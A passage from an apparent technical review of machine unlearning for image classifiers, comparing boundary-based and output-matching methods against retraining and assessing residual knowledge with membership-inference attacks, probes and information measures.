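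The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The original and retrained networks must have almost no loss on their own training data, and fine-tuning must be a single gradient step with a learning rate of $1/\beta$.

The bound improves on the starting distance only if $C$ is greater than $L\delta$. Otherwise the step may still help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The bound is tighter for close copies and smooth networks, because they make $L\delta$ small.

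For the theorem to guarantee progress, the copy must also fool the retrained network. The original network has almost no loss on $x$, and its loss can rise by at most $L\delta$ on the way to $x'$. The first term of $C$ can therefore cancel $L\delta$ but never exceed it. For the bound to improve, the fine-tuned network's loss on the copy must be greater than the retrained network's two losses combined:

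$$\ell(\theta'; x', y') > \ell(\theta_R; x, y) + \ell(\theta_R; x', y')$$

This requirement is surprising, because the fine-tuned network has just trained on the copy and the retrained network never has. With two classes, the original network already gives the copy its wrong label, so its loss there is below $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Under the theorem's assumptions, the gradient step can't raise that loss noticeably. The retrained network's loss on the copy must then also be below 0.69, so it must give the copy the same wrong label.

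For example, suppose $L = 2$ and $\delta = 0.4$, so $L\delta = 0.8$:

| Quantity | Copy fools the retrained network | Copy doesn't fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Original network's loss on the copy, true label | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned network's loss on the copy, wrong label | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Retrained network's loss on the image, true label | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Retrained network's loss on the copy, wrong label | 0.30 | 1.61 |
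| $C$ | 1.00 | −0.31 |

Only in the first case is $C$ greater than 0.8, so only there does the theorem guarantee progress.

The assumption of near-zero training loss is fairly realistic, since these networks classify almost all their training images correctly. The convexity assumption does not hold for deep networks, and AMUN fine-tunes for ten epochs instead of taking one step. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of success.

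For deep networks, the theorem is more useful for making predictions than as a guarantee. The results supported its prediction about close copies fairly well, since the weaker search found more distant copies and forgetting got worse when the retain set was missing. The theorem also predicts that AMUN should be less effective for larger forget sets, because a network retrained on less data has a higher loss on the forgotten images. When the forget set grew from a tenth to half of CIFAR-10, AMUN's average gap rose from 1.94 to 2.51 without the retain set, as predicted, but fell from 0.62 to 0.33 with it.

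### Is the nearest class the one retraining would choose?

Boundary Shrink gives each forgotten image the label of a class across a nearby boundary. According to *CoUn*, a retrained network classifies forgotten images by how similar their content is to that of the retained ones. Distance to a boundary in input space, however, also depends on how steeply the scores change. If the gap between the "cat" and "frog" scores closes steeply, the frog boundary may be the nearest one to a picture of a cat, even though a network that had never seen a cat would probably choose "dog". Training on cats may also have pushed the dog boundary away from them, just as training on automobiles probably lowered the truck scores of automobile images.

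Choosing the nearest class by features, as Li and colleagues do, seems closer to how a retrained network behaves, although those features also come from the original network. When they remove a whole class, GSUO scatters the class's features and moves their average towards the centre of all the retained features, without choosing a nearest class. In a test that removed one of ten people from a face-recognition network, accuracy on the forgotten person was zero even when either step was left out. Test accuracy on the other people fell from 89.11% to 88.22% without the scattering, and to 84.78% without the move towards the centre. Both steps therefore helped preserve the other classes, but a common centre may be a poor target for a class such as trucks, which closely resembles only one other.

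Accuracy on the forget set can't show which label is right, because it counts every wrong class the same. Even the share of images assigned to each class is weak evidence. The retrained network in *CoUn*, for example, classified about 69% of forgotten trucks as automobiles and most of the rest as airplanes or ships. If another method assigned labels at random in the same proportions, it would agree with the retrained network on only about 51% of the trucks. A better test would compare the method's label with the retrained network's label for each image. Two separately retrained networks would also disagree on some images, so their rate of agreement would be a fair target for the method.

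## Which approach comes closer to retraining, and what it costs retained examples

AMUN and datamodel matching have produced some of the best results in unlearning random samples, but researchers tested them against different baselines and with different measures. Most direct comparisons between boundary methods and output matching involve unlearning whole classes, and nearly all come from researchers proposing their own method.

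### Random samples

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared AMUN with six other methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained three original networks, drew three random forget sets of each size and ran every method three times on each combination, which makes 27 runs per method. They ran all the baselines themselves for ten epochs each, and chose the learning rates, between 0.000001 and 0.1, on a separate forget set. Where a method allowed it, they tested it both with and without the retain set. The table gives average gaps from the retrained model:

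| Method | 10% removed, with retain set | 50% removed, with retain set | 10% removed, without | 50% removed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 2.06 | 2.17 | – | – |
| Further training that favours small parameters | 2.16 | 2.67 | – | – |
| Random labels | 1.74 | 1.38 | 4.31 | 4.29 |
| Raising the error on the forget set | 4.28 | 4.62 | 68.53 | 5.13 |
| Boundary Shrink | 3.48 | 32.01 | 4.20 | 4.40 |
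| SalUn | 1.44 | 1.36 | 4.11 | 4.40 |
| AMUN | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.94 | 2.51 |
| AMUN limited to SalUn's parameters | 0.68 | 0.36 | 1.77 | 2.00 |

Some of the reported gaps for half the data are too small given the paper's accuracies and AUCs. AMUN's 0.33 should be at least 0.57, and Boundary Shrink's 4.40 should be at least 5.77. AMUN still leads every column, either alone or combined with SalUn. The combination helps only when the retain set is missing, probably because retained images otherwise keep the network from changing too much.

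Without the retain set, a gap of about 4 means a method did almost nothing. After Boundary Shrink, random labels or SalUn, the network still classified 100% of the forgotten images correctly, and the membership attack identified them with an AUC of 61% to 62%. Tuning had evidently selected steps so small that they barely changed the network. If an untouched network has an AUC of 62% and a test accuracy of 94.5%, its gap with a tenth of the data removed is $(5.5 + 0 + 0.2 + 12)/4 = 4.4$. AMUN's gap of 1.94 is a real improvement on that.

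Boundary Shrink's gap of 32.01 has a different cause, which is that the method cut accuracy in that setting to about 55% on both the retained images and those it was meant to forget. When the researchers repeated the comparison with an older membership score, Boundary Shrink's gap was only 6.77, but the network still classified every image it was meant to forget correctly, so it had forgotten nothing. Chen and colleagues designed Boundary Shrink to remove whole classes, not random samples. AMUN also had the smallest gaps with the older score, at 0.59 and 1.37 with the retain set, compared with 1.56 and 3.06 for SalUn.

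None of the six baselines trains the model to match a teacher's outputs or a prediction of the retrained model's outputs. AMUN's lead is therefore good evidence that it works better than training on wrong labels or raising the error on the examples to be forgotten, but not that it works better than datamodel matching.

### Part of a class

In *Towards Aligned Data Forgetting via Twin Machine Unlearning*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared a boundary-based method with Bad Teacher, a teacher method that copies an untrained network's outputs on the forget set. They removed 100 images from a single class, so the retrained model could still recognise most of them.

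Twin Machine Unlearning tries to predict which forgotten images a retrained model would get wrong, and raises the error only on those. To learn to predict this, the researchers build a similar problem with a known answer. They fine-tune the original network on the test set and call the result the twin. The original network never trained on the test set, so it serves as the twin retrained without that data. Its mistakes on test images provide the labels for training a small classifier, which the researchers then apply to the forget set.

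The classifier uses three clues about each image:

- its distance from similar retained images inside the network
- how far a small adversarial alteration shifts the output, a rough measure of closeness to the boundary
- its loss after one or two epochs of training a new network

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forget set differed from the retrained model's by 4.2 points on average, compared with 8.0 for Bad Teacher. On a set of celebrity faces, the differences were 3.0 and 10.7 points.

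The boundary clue probably contributed little to this result. Used alone, it predicted whether the retrained model would classify a forgotten image correctly with 85.1% accuracy, averaged over the ten classes. Always predicting "correct" would have scored 86.9%, the share of these images that the retrained models classified correctly. All three clues together reached 88.8%, only slightly more than the 88.3% from early loss alone. Bad Teacher is also a weak representative of output matching, because its target comes from an untrained network.

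### Whole classes

In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, researchers ran both of Chen and colleagues' boundary methods alongside DELETE and null-space calibration. They removed one random class of CIFAR-10 or ten random classes of CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-18 and averaged three runs. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten training images and on test images from the remaining classes, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10: forget | CIFAR-10: test | CIFAR-100: forget | CIFAR-100: test |
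|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.00 | 94.71 | 0.00 | 76.31 |
| Boundary Shrink | 3.82 | 87.23 | 7.06 | 11.19 |
| Boundary Expanding | 0.00 | 93.46 | 8.70 | 76.31 |
| Null-space calibration | 0.00 | 93.92 | 0.62 | 73.89 |
| DELETE | 0.00 | 94.03 | 0.12 | 73.49 |

DELETE comes closer to retraining than Boundary Shrink in every column, and neither method needs retained images. On CIFAR-100, Boundary Shrink ruined the network, and random labels and SalUn did much the same, leaving test accuracy below 18%. All three train the forgotten images on hard wrong labels, whereas DELETE and Boundary Expanding don't force those images into particular remaining classes.

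Boundary Expanding did much better than Boundary Shrink here, although Chen and colleagues had found the opposite on a smaller network. This reversal is a reason to distrust rankings from a single network. On CIFAR-100, Boundary Expanding matched the retrained model's test accuracy exactly but still recognised almost 9% of the forgotten training images.

Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni's *RKLU* tests a simpler output target, which divides the forgotten class's probability equally among the other classes and leaves the forgotten class at zero. Suppose cat is the forgotten class and the original network gives a picture 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck. The target is then 0.53 for dog and 0.47 for truck, while DELETE's would be 0.80 and 0.20. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the target is almost an even split when the network is confident.

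After removing one TinyImageNet class, the networks had these accuracies on the remaining classes, in percent:

| Network | Retraining | Boundary Shrink | JiT | RKLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 67.12 | 55.67 | 63.10 | 63.59 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.34 | 57.21 | 52.00 | 66.47 |
| Vision transformer | 80.20 | 84.06 | 83.26 | 84.07 |

Accuracy on the forgotten class was between 0% and 4% for all three methods. Every figure reported for that class is a multiple of 2%, so accuracy was probably measured on 50 images, and the methods differed by at most two images.

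RKLU has a clear lead over Boundary Shrink on the two convolutional networks and ties with it on the vision transformer. When Kumar and colleagues removed part of a broader class from the vision transformer, Boundary Shrink came closer to retraining. The retrained model classified 11% of forgotten images and 94.87% of retained ones correctly, compared with 4% and 94.20% after Boundary Shrink and 0% and 90.59% after RKLU.

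Two features of the design weaken these results. The researchers ran Boundary Shrink from its official code and describe adjusting the number of epochs only for their own method. The retrained networks also scored four to five points below the original ones on the remaining classes. Removing one class out of 200 shouldn't lower their scores that much, so the retrained networks may have had too little training to be a good standard.

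RKLU is no better suited than Boundary Shrink to forgetting random samples. Using it to remove 500 random CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18 lowered test accuracy from 95.32% to 82.49%, whereas retraining without those images, 1% of the data, would hardly have changed it. Output targets have the advantage of working on text. On DistilBERT, a text classifier, RKLU reduced accuracy on one forgotten newsgroup to zero, while accuracy on the others was 69.83%, compared with 70.96% after retraining.

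### Retained images near the forgotten class

Average accuracy can hide damage near the boundary that a method has moved. To look for such damage, *Unlearning's Blind Spots* ranked the remaining test images by how close their features were to the centre of the forgotten class in the original network. In CIFAR-10, the nearest 2% are 180 images per run.

| Method | Accuracy, nearest 2% | Accuracy, nearest 10% | Accuracy, all remaining |
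|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 57.78 | 77.56 | 93.98 |
| Retraining | 81.11 | 84.11 | 94.71 |
| Boundary Shrink | 54.44 | 66.33 | 87.23 |
| Boundary Expanding | 75.56 | 78.67 | 93.46 |
| Null-space calibration | 75.56 | 79.56 | 93.92 |
| DELETE | 74.44 | 78.78 | 94.03 |

Retraining raises accuracy by 23 points on the retained images nearest the forgotten class. These images resemble that class, and a network that has never seen it can't confuse them with it. Most of the unlearning methods also gain accuracy on these images, so they look harmless when compared with the original network. Compared with the retrained network, DELETE is less than a point less accurate overall but almost 7 points less accurate on the nearest 2%. Boundary Shrink is 7 points less accurate overall and 27 points less accurate on the nearest 2%.

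Null-space calibration limits such damage much as CovarNav does, by allowing only parameter changes that barely affect each layer's response to retained images. It protects nearby images far better than Boundary Shrink does, but Boundary Expanding did equally well on the nearest 2% without using any retained images.

A developer without the retain set can't select nearby retained images, so the same researchers proposed a measure that needs only the forget set. They alter each forgotten image $x$ to push it towards or across the boundary, changing no pixel value by more than $\epsilon = 0.03$, and compare two sets of outputs on the altered image $x'$:

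$$\mathrm{OU}@\epsilon = \text{average of } D\big(\tilde{p}(x'),\, q(x')\big)$$

$\tilde{p}$ is the original network's output after masking the forgotten class and rescaling the rest, and $q$ is the unlearned network's output. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the masked output is 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for truck, an unlearned output of 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.02, and an output of 0.3 and 0.7 has a divergence of 0.13.

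On CIFAR-10, the over-unlearning scores (lower is better) were 0.10 for Boundary Expanding, 0.12 for DELETE, 0.14 for Boundary Shrink, 0.16 for null-space calibration and 0.24 for retraining. Retraining scores worst, so the measure can't be tracking distance from retraining. Networks score better when they keep the original's relative probabilities, and retraining changes those, for example by making automobiles look much more like trucks. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* defends the measure by arguing that retraining isn't the right reference when the goal is to stop a model from recognising a class.

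Even for that goal, the measure does not reliably reflect accuracy. Null-space calibration scores slightly worse on it than Boundary Shrink, although its accuracy on the nearest 2% is 21 points higher.

The same researchers' method, Spotter, combines a search near the boundary with output matching. It trains the network on masked outputs for the forgotten images, as DELETE does, and also for altered copies of them, so it fixes outputs around each image as well as for the image itself. A further term scatters the forgotten class's features. Spotter's training reduces almost the same quantity that the OU score measures, so its accuracies are better evidence than its OU score of 0.02. It classified 77.22% of the nearest 2% correctly, more than any other unlearning method in the table. When the researchers removed 500 people from a face-recognition network, accuracy on the remaining people's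 training images was 98.89% with Spotter, 86.83% with DELETE and 98.93% after retraining.

### Related classes that share a label

The damage can be much worse when forgotten and retained images have the same label. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, trained a ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes and then removed aquarium fish from the class "fish". They measured accuracy separately for the four other kinds of fish and for everything else. The table gives training accuracy in percent:

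| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.99 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Further training on the retain set | 76.67 | 99.47 | 99.47 |
| SCRUB | 4.47 | 58.65 | 82.67 |
| SalUn | 3.20 | 52.27 | 86.35 |
| DELETE | 0.00 | 3.57 | 98.37 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 0.00 | 98.17 | 98.44 |

DELETE teaches the network not to classify aquarium fish as fish. The other fish have similar features, so they lose the label too. The usual average over all retained images would still be about 94.5%, because only 4 of the 99 retained subclasses are fish. A vision transformer showed the same pattern after DELETE removed dogs from "mammals", with 39.45% accuracy on the other mammals and 99.47% on everything else.

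Cheng and colleagues avoid this by working in two stages. They first raise the loss on the forget set while holding the average loss on unrelated images at its original value. Then they repair performance on the related images, using only the part of each update that leaves the other two losses unchanged to a first approximation. For example, if the best step for the other fish is $(3, 4)$ and only the first coordinate affects those two losses, the method takes the step $(0, 4)$.

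The researchers also penalise changes in the whole distribution of losses on the forget set, because individual losses can change while the average stays the same. For example, if two aquarium fish images each have a loss of 4, the repair might change the losses to 0.1 and 7.9. The average would still be 4, but the network would now recognise one of the fish. To calculate the penalty, the researchers sort the old and new losses, pair them in order and take the root mean square of the differences, which is 3.9 in this example. Without the penalty, accuracy on aquarium fish climbed back to 18.87%.

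This is a good result for a developer who wants the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, which was Cheng and colleagues' goal. They didn't compare their method with a retrained model or a boundary method. A network retrained without aquarium fish would probably still recognise some of them as fish, having learned from the other four kinds, as retrained networks did with removed subclasses in Foster and colleagues' tests. Boundary Shrink would probably also push accuracy below a retrained network's, since it too trains the network away from the label "fish".

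### Privacy of the retained examples

Unlearning can also expose people who never asked for deletion. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers someone who can query a model before and after unlearning. Such access is plausible because a person who requests deletion may want to check that it happened.

The attack records how much the probability of the correct label changes:

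$$\Delta(x, y) = p_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - p_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the original network gives two images a probability of 0.99, and after unlearning one stays at 0.99 while the other drops to 0.90. The original probabilities don't distinguish the images, but the change suggests that the stable one was in the training data. The network fitted its retained images closely, so their probabilities stay high. Its predictions for unseen images rely on general patterns, and removing training data weakens some of these.

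To set a threshold, the attacker trains similar networks, unlearns data from them and records the changes for images known to be in or out of the training data. The attacker then converts each change with $\log\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}$, which maps the range from −1 to 1 onto all real numbers, and fits one bell curve to retained images and another to unseen ones. The attacker classifies an image as training data if its change is more likely under the first curve. Xue and colleagues report that the attack works on several datasets and network designs.

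Exact deletion should also cause this leak, because a retrained network still fits the retained images closely, while its predictions for unseen images differ from the original network's. Keeping changes local, as AMUN is meant to do, might reduce the difference between the two groups, while heavy over-unlearning could increase it by changing predictions for more unseen images. A developer could also limit the risk by not letting anyone query both versions of the network.

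### Data, time and repeated requests

| Method | Retained images | Work before any request | Work for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMUN | Optional, but the gap triples without them at 10% | None | Search for copies, then fine-tuning |
| Boundary Shrink | None | None | One-step search, then fine-tuning |
| Boundary Expanding | None | None | Fine-tuning |
| Null-space calibration | Needed | None | Finding safe directions, then fine-tuning |
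| DELETE and RKLU | None | None | Fine-tuning |
| Datamodel matching | A sample of about 4% | At least as much as training the model | Fine-tuning |

AMUN's search can take up most of its time. If one forward and backward pass for one image is a unit of work, retraining on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, as Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did, takes 9 million units. If the search tries three radii for each of the 5,000 forgotten images, with 50 steps per radius, it takes 750,000 units. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on the retained images, the forgotten images and the copies take another 550,000. Together, the search and fine-tuning take about a seventh of the work of retraining.

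With half the data removed, retraining takes only 5 million units because fewer images remain, while AMUN takes about 4.5 million. The saving is now so small that a developer who has the retain set might as well retrain. The weaker search would take fewer units, but it gave a larger gap in every setting.

In the AMUN experiments with five successive removal requests, AMUN beat all the other methods in every round when it searched for new copies each time. All methods kept the settings chosen for removing 5,000 images at once, so some might have done better if tuned for the smaller requests. Overshooting can also improve the score used to rank the methods.

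Whole classes may be easier to remove one after another. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Spotter removed ten classes from CIFAR-100, one per round. Accuracy stayed at or below 0.3% on forgotten training images and at or above 99.5% on the remaining ones. Spotter doesn't train on the retain set, so its early rounds don't reinforce images that later requests will delete, whereas AMUN's can. The test didn't compare Spotter with other methods, and a public service would receive much more scattered requests than ten separate classes.

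## What remains after the predictions have changed

A network can pass the usual tests of unlearning while keeping almost everything it learned from the forget set. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately superficial method. They removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 by training only the last layer, with the original network's outputs as targets and the forgotten class masked, as in DELETE. The earlier layers stayed the same, so they still computed the same features for every image.

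The process took about six seconds, while retraining took more than two and a half hours. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero, and test accuracy was 95.22%, close to the retrained network's 95.64%. The membership score was also closer to the retrained network's than those of five established methods, including SalUn. A boundary method could be just as superficial, because it can move the boundary by lowering one class's offset without changing any features.

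Both families of methods can therefore hide what a network learned instead of removing it. Some traces show up in the network's predictions on slightly altered images or in which wrong class it chooses. Others can be detected only with access to the network's internals.

### Predictions beside a forgotten image

Many membership attacks on unlearned networks need the original network for comparison, or at least the unlearned network's probabilities. Tang and colleagues' attack, Apollo, uses only the labels the unlearned network predicts.

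The attack exploits two ways an unlearned network can differ from a retrained one near a forgotten image. In under-unlearning, the unlearned network still gives an altered copy the image's correct label, although a retrained network would not. Over-unlearning is the reverse, where only the retrained network gives the copy the correct label. Neither can happen if the copy is so close to the image that the image's margin guarantees the copy's label in both networks. The attacker can't query a retrained network, so they estimate its behaviour by training similar networks on similar data.

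Tang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 20,000 images, unlearned a random tenth of them, and tried to tell 200 forgotten images from 200 test images. The table shows the share of forgotten images that Apollo detected on CIFAR-100, at the lowest false-alarm rate it could reach for each method. The last column gives the result of a stronger attack, which uses probabilities, at the same false-alarm rate. SFR-on, like SalUn, accounts for each parameter's importance. All figures are percentages.

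| Method | False alarms | Detected by Apollo | Detected using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Further training on the retain set | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Raising the error on the forget set | 0.5 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| Bad Teacher | 13.5 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| SCRUB | 5.0 | 41.5 | 12.5 |
| SalUn | 1.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| SFR-on | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

After SCRUB, Apollo correctly flagged 83 of the 200 forgotten images and wrongly flagged 10 of the 200 unseen ones. After retraining, it flagged three forgotten images and two unseen ones, which is no better than guessing. It detected a higher share of forgotten images after Bad Teacher than after SCRUB, but also wrongly flagged 27 unseen ones. Its flags were most often correct after unlearning by raising the error, when it flagged 31 forgotten images and only one unseen image.

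Equal group sizes make the attack look more useful than it might be in practice. If a developer had removed only 10 of 1,000 candidate images, Apollo's rates for SCRUB would give about 4 correct detections and 50 false alarms.

Apollo was much weaker on CIFAR-10. It detected 21.5% of forgotten images after SCRUB, with 4.0% false alarms, but only 4.0% after Bad Teacher, with 2.5% false alarms. For retraining, the figures were 5.0% and 4.5%. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to CIFAR-100's smaller classes, which make the network's boundaries more sensitive to changes in the data. Hiding the probabilities can also protect a network considerably. A simple attack that used them detected 95% of forgotten CIFAR-10 images after Bad Teacher, at the same rate of false alarms as Apollo.

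Tang and colleagues did not test any boundary methods. Boundary Shrink would probably cause over-unlearning on random samples. AMUN's effect is harder to predict, because its copies cover only one direction from each forgotten image, so under-unlearning could remain in other directions. Tang and colleagues also did not test datamodel matching, the output-matching method with the best results on random samples.

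### Residual knowledge

Hsu and colleagues measure under-unlearning by comparing the unlearned network $m$ with a retrained network $a$. They make small random changes to a forgotten image $x$ with label $y$ and count how often each network still recognises it:

$$r_\tau(x, y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}$$

Here $x'$ is a random point within distance $\tau$ of the image. If the unlearned network recognises 60 of 100 altered copies and the retrained network recognises 50, the ratio is 1.2. Hsu and colleagues call a ratio above 1 residual knowledge, and they average the ratio over the forget set.

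They also state incorrectly that the ratio can equal 1 only if the two networks are the same. If each network recognises a different 50 of the 100 copies, the ratio is 1 even though their results differ on every copy. The average across images can also be 1 when the ratio is 1.5 for one image and 0.5 for another.

Two networks whose boundaries differ slightly can agree on an image but disagree on a nearly identical one, because in a space with thousands of dimensions even a slight difference can be close to almost any image. Suppose two networks disagree on one half of a sphere with radius 1. In three dimensions, about 5% of the other half lies within 0.05 of the region where they disagree. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, more than 99% of it does.

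Hsu and colleagues use a theorem based on this geometry to claim that disagreement near an image is "inevitable", which overstates their result. The theorem assumes that the networks disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. This may be realistic, since most possible inputs are meaningless noise, but photographs are not random points on a sphere. The theorem also guarantees disagreement only with some probability, which can be just a few percent when the unlearned networks closely resemble retrained ones.

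The experiments are better evidence that the problem is real. Hsu and colleagues removed half of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. When they altered the images by changes of size 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge. Further training on the retain set left about as much residual knowledge as the original network had. Raising the error on the forget set took the ratio below 1 even for unaltered images, which is over-unlearning.

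Their remedy, RURK, looks for altered copies that the network still classifies correctly. It raises the loss on these copies while continuing to train on the retain set:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x \in D_r} \mathcal{L}(x, y, w) \; - \; \frac{\lambda}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} \mathcal{L}(x', y, w)$$

AMUN's copies, by contrast, are ones the network already misclassifies. RURK's second term can grow without limit, so the formula has no natural stopping point.

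The table compares RURK with SCRUB and with NegGrad+, which, unlike RURK, raises the error on the unaltered forgotten images. The last column shows how many epochs each network needed to relearn the forget set.

| Method | Error on forgotten images (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Average gap | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 9.47 | 93.30 | 0 | 17 |
| RURK | 14.63 | 92.60 | 2.65 | More than 30 |
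| NegGrad+ | 14.00 | 92.02 | 2.71 | 1 |
| SCRUB | 12.45 | 92.70 | 4.84 | More than 30 |

RURK and NegGrad+ have almost the same average gap, but the network relearned the forgotten images in a single epoch after NegGrad+. This is strong evidence that NegGrad+ left some information about those images in the network. RURK seems to have overcorrected, since the forgotten images were harder for its network to learn than for the retrained network.

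RURK kept the ratio close to 1 for very small changes and lowered it for larger ones. Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 tolerable because the network no longer recognises the forgotten images. This makes sense for one of their examples, in which someone leaves a face-recognition payment system and an impostor tries to get a slightly altered picture of them accepted. A ratio below 1 is less reassuring for privacy, because it is a sign of over-unlearning, which Apollo can exploit.

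### The choice of wrong class

A network that has unlearned automobiles may still give them lower truck scores than a network retrained without them would. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used this difference to build a class membership inference attack, presented at ICML in 2026. The attack examines predictions for related classes to detect whether a supposedly forgotten class influenced the network.

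They report that the attack worked against many of the leading class-unlearning methods. Methods that only mask the forgotten class are an obvious target. Similarity reweighting, the researchers' proposed remedy, reduces the leak.

Boundary Shrink could leave a similar trace wherever the class across the nearest boundary differs from the one a retrained network would predict. The attack is probably less effective against a class that doesn't closely resemble any other, because it is harder to guess how a retrained network would classify images from that class.

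This attack reveals something about a whole class, rather than a single image as most membership attacks do. In face recognition, where each class is a person, it could still reveal that a particular person was once in the training data.

### What a new last layer can recover

A linear probe tests the network's features. The researcher freezes everything before the last layer, trains a new last layer on labelled images that include the forgotten class, and measures how well the network recognises that class. A high score shows that the features separate the class from the others, but not that the network learned those features from the forgotten images. A network that has learned about wheels and windows from trucks may well be able to distinguish automobiles too.

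The retrained network's score is therefore needed for comparison. Jeon and colleagues trained new last layers on 2% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the forgotten class was at most 41% with the retrained network's features, but over 82% with features from networks unlearned with Bad Teacher, SalUn or random labels. The 36% to 78% that a probe recovered after Boundary Shrink is weak evidence without the retrained network's score on the same classes.

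*Source-Free Class Relearning* applied two further tests to Boundary Shrink, nine other methods, and retrained networks. One test restores the forgotten class's part of the last layer using five real photographs. The other retrains the last layer on artificial features, without any photographs. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on the forgotten class after these tests, in percent, averaged over ten classes for each dataset.

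| Dataset | Photographs used | Retrained | Boundary Shrink | DELETE | Bad Teacher | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 10.5 | 40.9 | 75.9 | 70.9 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 32.7 | 70.5 | 95.2 | 96.2 | 33.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 39.6 | 58.2 | 55.0 | 88.3 | 47.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 46.7 | 82.0 | 61.4 | 97.1 | 75.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 5 | 4.2 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 86.2 | 59.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 39.4 | 24.8 | 33.8 | 44.2 | 35.8 |

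On CIFAR-10, both tests recovered much more after Boundary Shrink than after retraining, and more still after DELETE. DELETE's outputs are usually closer to a retrained network's than Boundary Shrink's are, so a closer match in outputs doesn't mean that less remains inside the network. A likely explanation is that a network can reach DELETE's target by lowering one class's score and changing little else, as the six-second method did.

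On CIFAR-100, though, the tests recovered more after Boundary Shrink than after DELETE. On TinyImageNet, the test without photographs recovered less after either method than after retraining, while the test with five photographs recovered over ten times as much. One test may recover a class that another can't, so a low score doesn't prove that the information is gone.

The retrained network's score also varies from class to class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* combines the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, $R_f$, with the retained accuracy that survives, $R_r$, in a relearning score:

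$$RS = \frac{2 R_r R_f}{R_r + R_f}, \qquad R_r = 1 - \text{drop in retained accuracy}$$

If accuracy on the forgotten class rises by 60 points and retained accuracy falls by 4, the score is $2 \times 0.96 \times 0.60 / 1.56 = 0.74$. In the CIFAR-10 test without photographs, the scores for automobiles were 0.80 after Boundary Shrink and 0.22 after retraining. For birds, both scores were 0.63. Boundary Shrink therefore left a clear trace of automobiles, but this test detected no more trace of birds than in a network never trained on them.

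Some retrained networks score very high. With a vision transformer on TinyImageNet, both tests raised the retrained network's average accuracy on the forgotten class from zero to 84.6%. DELETE's scores of 91.8% with photographs and 97.0% without them look much less alarming compared with that figure.

### Measuring the information in each layer

Probes of the last layer can miss information in earlier layers. Jeon and colleagues' Information Difference Index covers several layers, using mutual information, which measures how much an image's features reduce uncertainty about something else. Here that is $Y$, whether the image belongs to the forget set. If $Z_\ell$ is the features at layer $\ell$, and $u$, $r$ and $o$ mark the unlearned, retrained and original networks, the index is

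$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \left[I(Z_\ell^{u}; Y) - I(Z_\ell^{r}; Y)\right]}{\sum_\ell \left[I(Z_\ell^{o}; Y) - I(Z_\ell^{r}; Y)\right]}.$$

Suppose the totals are 2.2 for the original network, 1.9 for the retrained one and 2.1 for the unlearned one. The index is then $0.2/0.3 = 0.67$, so two-thirds of the excess information remains. The index is 1 for the original network and 0 for the retrained one. A negative score means the unlearned network's features hold less information about the forget set than the retrained network's do.

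| Method | One CIFAR-10 class | Five ImageNet classes | Random tenth of CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last layer only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random labels | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| SalUn | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| COLA | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

COLA, Jeon and colleagues' own method, tightens the clusters of retained images so that forgotten images collapse into them, then trains the whole network on the retain set. A variant designed for random samples produced the result in the last column. COLA scored very well and kept test accuracy at 95.36% after removing the CIFAR-10 class.

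The experiments included no boundary method. The random-label method is the most similar to Boundary Shrink in the table, but its score ranges from 0.08 to 1.00 depending on what the researchers removed, so it is a poor basis for predicting Boundary Shrink's score.

The retrained network's score is set to zero, but its features can still hold information about the forget set. An attack on the networks' internal activations identified images of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class with 94.9% success in a retrained network, compared with almost 100% in the original. Another network that scores zero matches the retrained one only in total, since an excess in one layer can cancel a shortfall in another.

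### Different features are not always remembered features

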